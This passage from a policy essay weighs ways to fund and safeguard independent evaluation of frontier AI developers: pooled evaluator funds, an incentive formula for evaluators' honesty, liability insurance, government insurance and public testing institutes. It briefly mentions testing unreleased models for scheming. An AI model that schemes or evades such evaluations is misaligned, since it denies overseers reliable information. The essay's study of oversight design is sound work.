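An IVO would bid for an assignment by submitting a plan that set out its questions, its methods and the evidence it needed. A committee would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices, so a cheap but careless bid should not win. The company could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not name a replacement.

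If the company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding records. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report. The public would get a statement of the result and the evaluation's scope and limitations.

The design borrows its compulsory fees from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to oversee financial auditors. By law, public companies and securities brokers pay for the PCAOB, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. A legislature can therefore make an industry pay for its own oversight without letting companies decide how much to give. But Kalkar and colleagues' plan goes well beyond this precedent, because the PCAOB does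 not assign auditors.

The Gujarat trial, which assigned auditors to factories at random, is the better precedent for assigning evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would rely more on the committee's judgement, because AI evaluators have different skills and someone who can test a classroom tutor may know nothing about cyberattacks. This is reasonable, but companies could lobby the committee. Choosing at random among the qualified bidders would reduce that risk if enough of them applied. Perhaps only two or three organisations can test an unreleased model for scheming, so the committee may have little choice of evaluator for that work.

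The largest practical objection is that most of these institutions do not exist. Kalkar and colleagues suggest introducing requirements in stages, as the methods improve. They also argue that developers should bear the cost because they create the risks and profit from the products. Several of them work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from a compulsory fund, but the argument is sound regardless of who makes it.

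### Does a pooled fund make honesty pay?

To apply the honesty condition to a pooled fund, it helps to count lost work and lost access separately:

*q* × *L* ≥ (*d*₁ × *V*₁) + (*d*₂ × *V*₂)

- *q* is still the chance of exposure, and *L* the cost of exposure.
- *d*₁ is the added chance of losing future work after a bad report, and *V*₁ is the value of that work.
- *d*₂ is the added chance of losing access that the developer grants voluntarily, and *V*₂ is the value of that access.

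In the earlier invented example, a false report has an expected cost of $1 million and an honest one puts $2 million of future work at risk. If the evaluator also uses the developer's unreleased models for donor-funded research worth $3 million, and reporting the fault makes it 20 percentage points more likely to lose access to them, honesty costs another $0.6 million (0.2 × $3 million). If the developer does the hiring, the total cost of honesty is $2.6 million, and the evaluator does better by hiding the fault.

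If a fund assigns the work, the developer cannot punish the evaluator by hiring someone else, so *d*₁ falls towards zero. Honesty then costs $0.6 million, less than the $1 million expected cost of a false report. But if the research were worth $6 million, honesty would cost $1.2 million and the evaluator would again have a reason to stay quiet, even though the developer did not control its fees.

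A pooled fund therefore works best when evaluators also have a legal right to the access they need. The FRONTIER Act and Kalkar and colleagues' arbitration authority would both help with access for the evaluation itself. Neither would clearly protect favours that a developer grants for other projects, such as free tokens or early use of a model. The fund could pay for the tokens, and evaluators could agree not to accept a developer's favours during an assignment and for some time afterwards.

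In practice *d*₁ might not reach zero either, because the administrator would become the client that evaluators needed to please. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping findings from the administrator and paying evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of how many faults they find. But developers would probably dispute harsh reports more often than positive ones, and an administrator who wanted to avoid disputes might start to favour evaluators whose work caused few of them.

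Secure work could also make evaluators lazy, because an evaluator that can be harsh without losing work may also be able to run the same easy tests every year. The oversight body would therefore examine a random sample of evaluations, plus the most important ones and those that drew credible complaints. It could make an IVO redo poor work at the IVO's own expense and stop giving it new assignments. These checks would raise *q*, though they would be better at catching unsupported conclusions than at identifying questions nobody had thought to investigate.

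### Insurers with their own money at stake

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead of letting them hire IVOs. An insurer would assess a developer's safety before setting the premium, and would pay out if the developer's AI caused harm the policy covered. An insurer that was too lenient with a dangerous developer would lose its own money through claims, even if no one else exposed its mistake. Developers would also have a reason to improve their safeguards, since doing so should lower their premiums.

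Developers could still shop around for a cheaper insurer. This would be less worrying than shopping around for an IVO, because an insurer that underestimated the risk would bear that risk itself.

The argument is strongest for frequent, moderate harms, which produce enough claims for an insurer to learn from, and much weaker for catastrophes. If a policy pays up to $1 billion, the insurer would lose the same amount whether an accident caused $1 billion of damage or $50 billion, so it would have no financial reason to care about the difference. And if a disaster has never happened, an insurer may collect premiums for years before anyone learns that they were too low. Koivula and Tlaie like the idea of discounts for companies that undergo credible evaluations, but they warn that AI's risks are more global and connected than those of the car industry.

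Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against AI disasters. Developers would have to join the programme if they trained models above a certain level of effective compute, a measure of computing power that takes account of more efficient algorithms. They would pay a risk-based fee for each training run, and independent experts would model the risks and do safety research. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is easier to measure than danger. But a fee based on effective compute alone would not reward better safeguards, because a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same for equally large runs.

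Insurers also often lack the information they need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. CSIS mainly describes businesses that use AI, but an insurer would face the same difficulty with a frontier developer, whose most important systems may be secret.

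Supporters can reply that compulsory insurance would give insurers more leverage, because a developer that refused to show its records could not get cover and so could not operate. That leverage would help only if insurers used it to prevent harm. A post for the Institute for Law and AI raises the possibility that they will "merely shield their policyholders from liability with legal maneuvering", even though its author works for the AI Underwriting Company, which hopes to profit from this market.

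An insurer would also have little reason to publish its findings, which would help rival insurers and anyone suing its customer. The public might see that a developer had insurance but not why its premium had doubled. A law could require insurers to report serious dangers to a regulator, but developers might then tell their insurers less.

### Public institutes do the work

Governments could also do the testing themselves. A public institute does not need developers' fees, and a law could give it the right to demand records and inspect a company repeatedly without an invitation. If the institute found something dangerous, a regulator could act on the result directly. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI already have the funding and some of the expertise, but they still need developers to cooperate.

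Supporters of private verification doubt that governments can keep up. Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. Kalkar and colleagues worry that political changes, tight budgets and limits on public salaries could weaken a government-run body that oversees IVOs, and the same problems would affect one that tests models. Governments are not always neutral either, and ministers can cut an institute's budget more quietly than they can abolish it.

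Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. Similar fees could help an AI institute hire more people without more taxpayer money. An agency that relies on fees may come to treat companies as customers, but a drug company cannot take its application to a more lenient agency. Private fees are so dangerous because AI developers can switch evaluators, and they could not do so under this arrangement.

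Public bodies can also use private experts without letting the company choose them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm and pick the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. An AI regulator with the same power could appoint METR or Apollo when it doubted a developer's account, and would need far fewer technical staff than if it tested every model.

A public institute could also repeat a random sample of private evaluators' tests, using money from the protected reserve in Kalkar and colleagues' fund. The institute would need access to the same version of the model and should be free to add harder tests.
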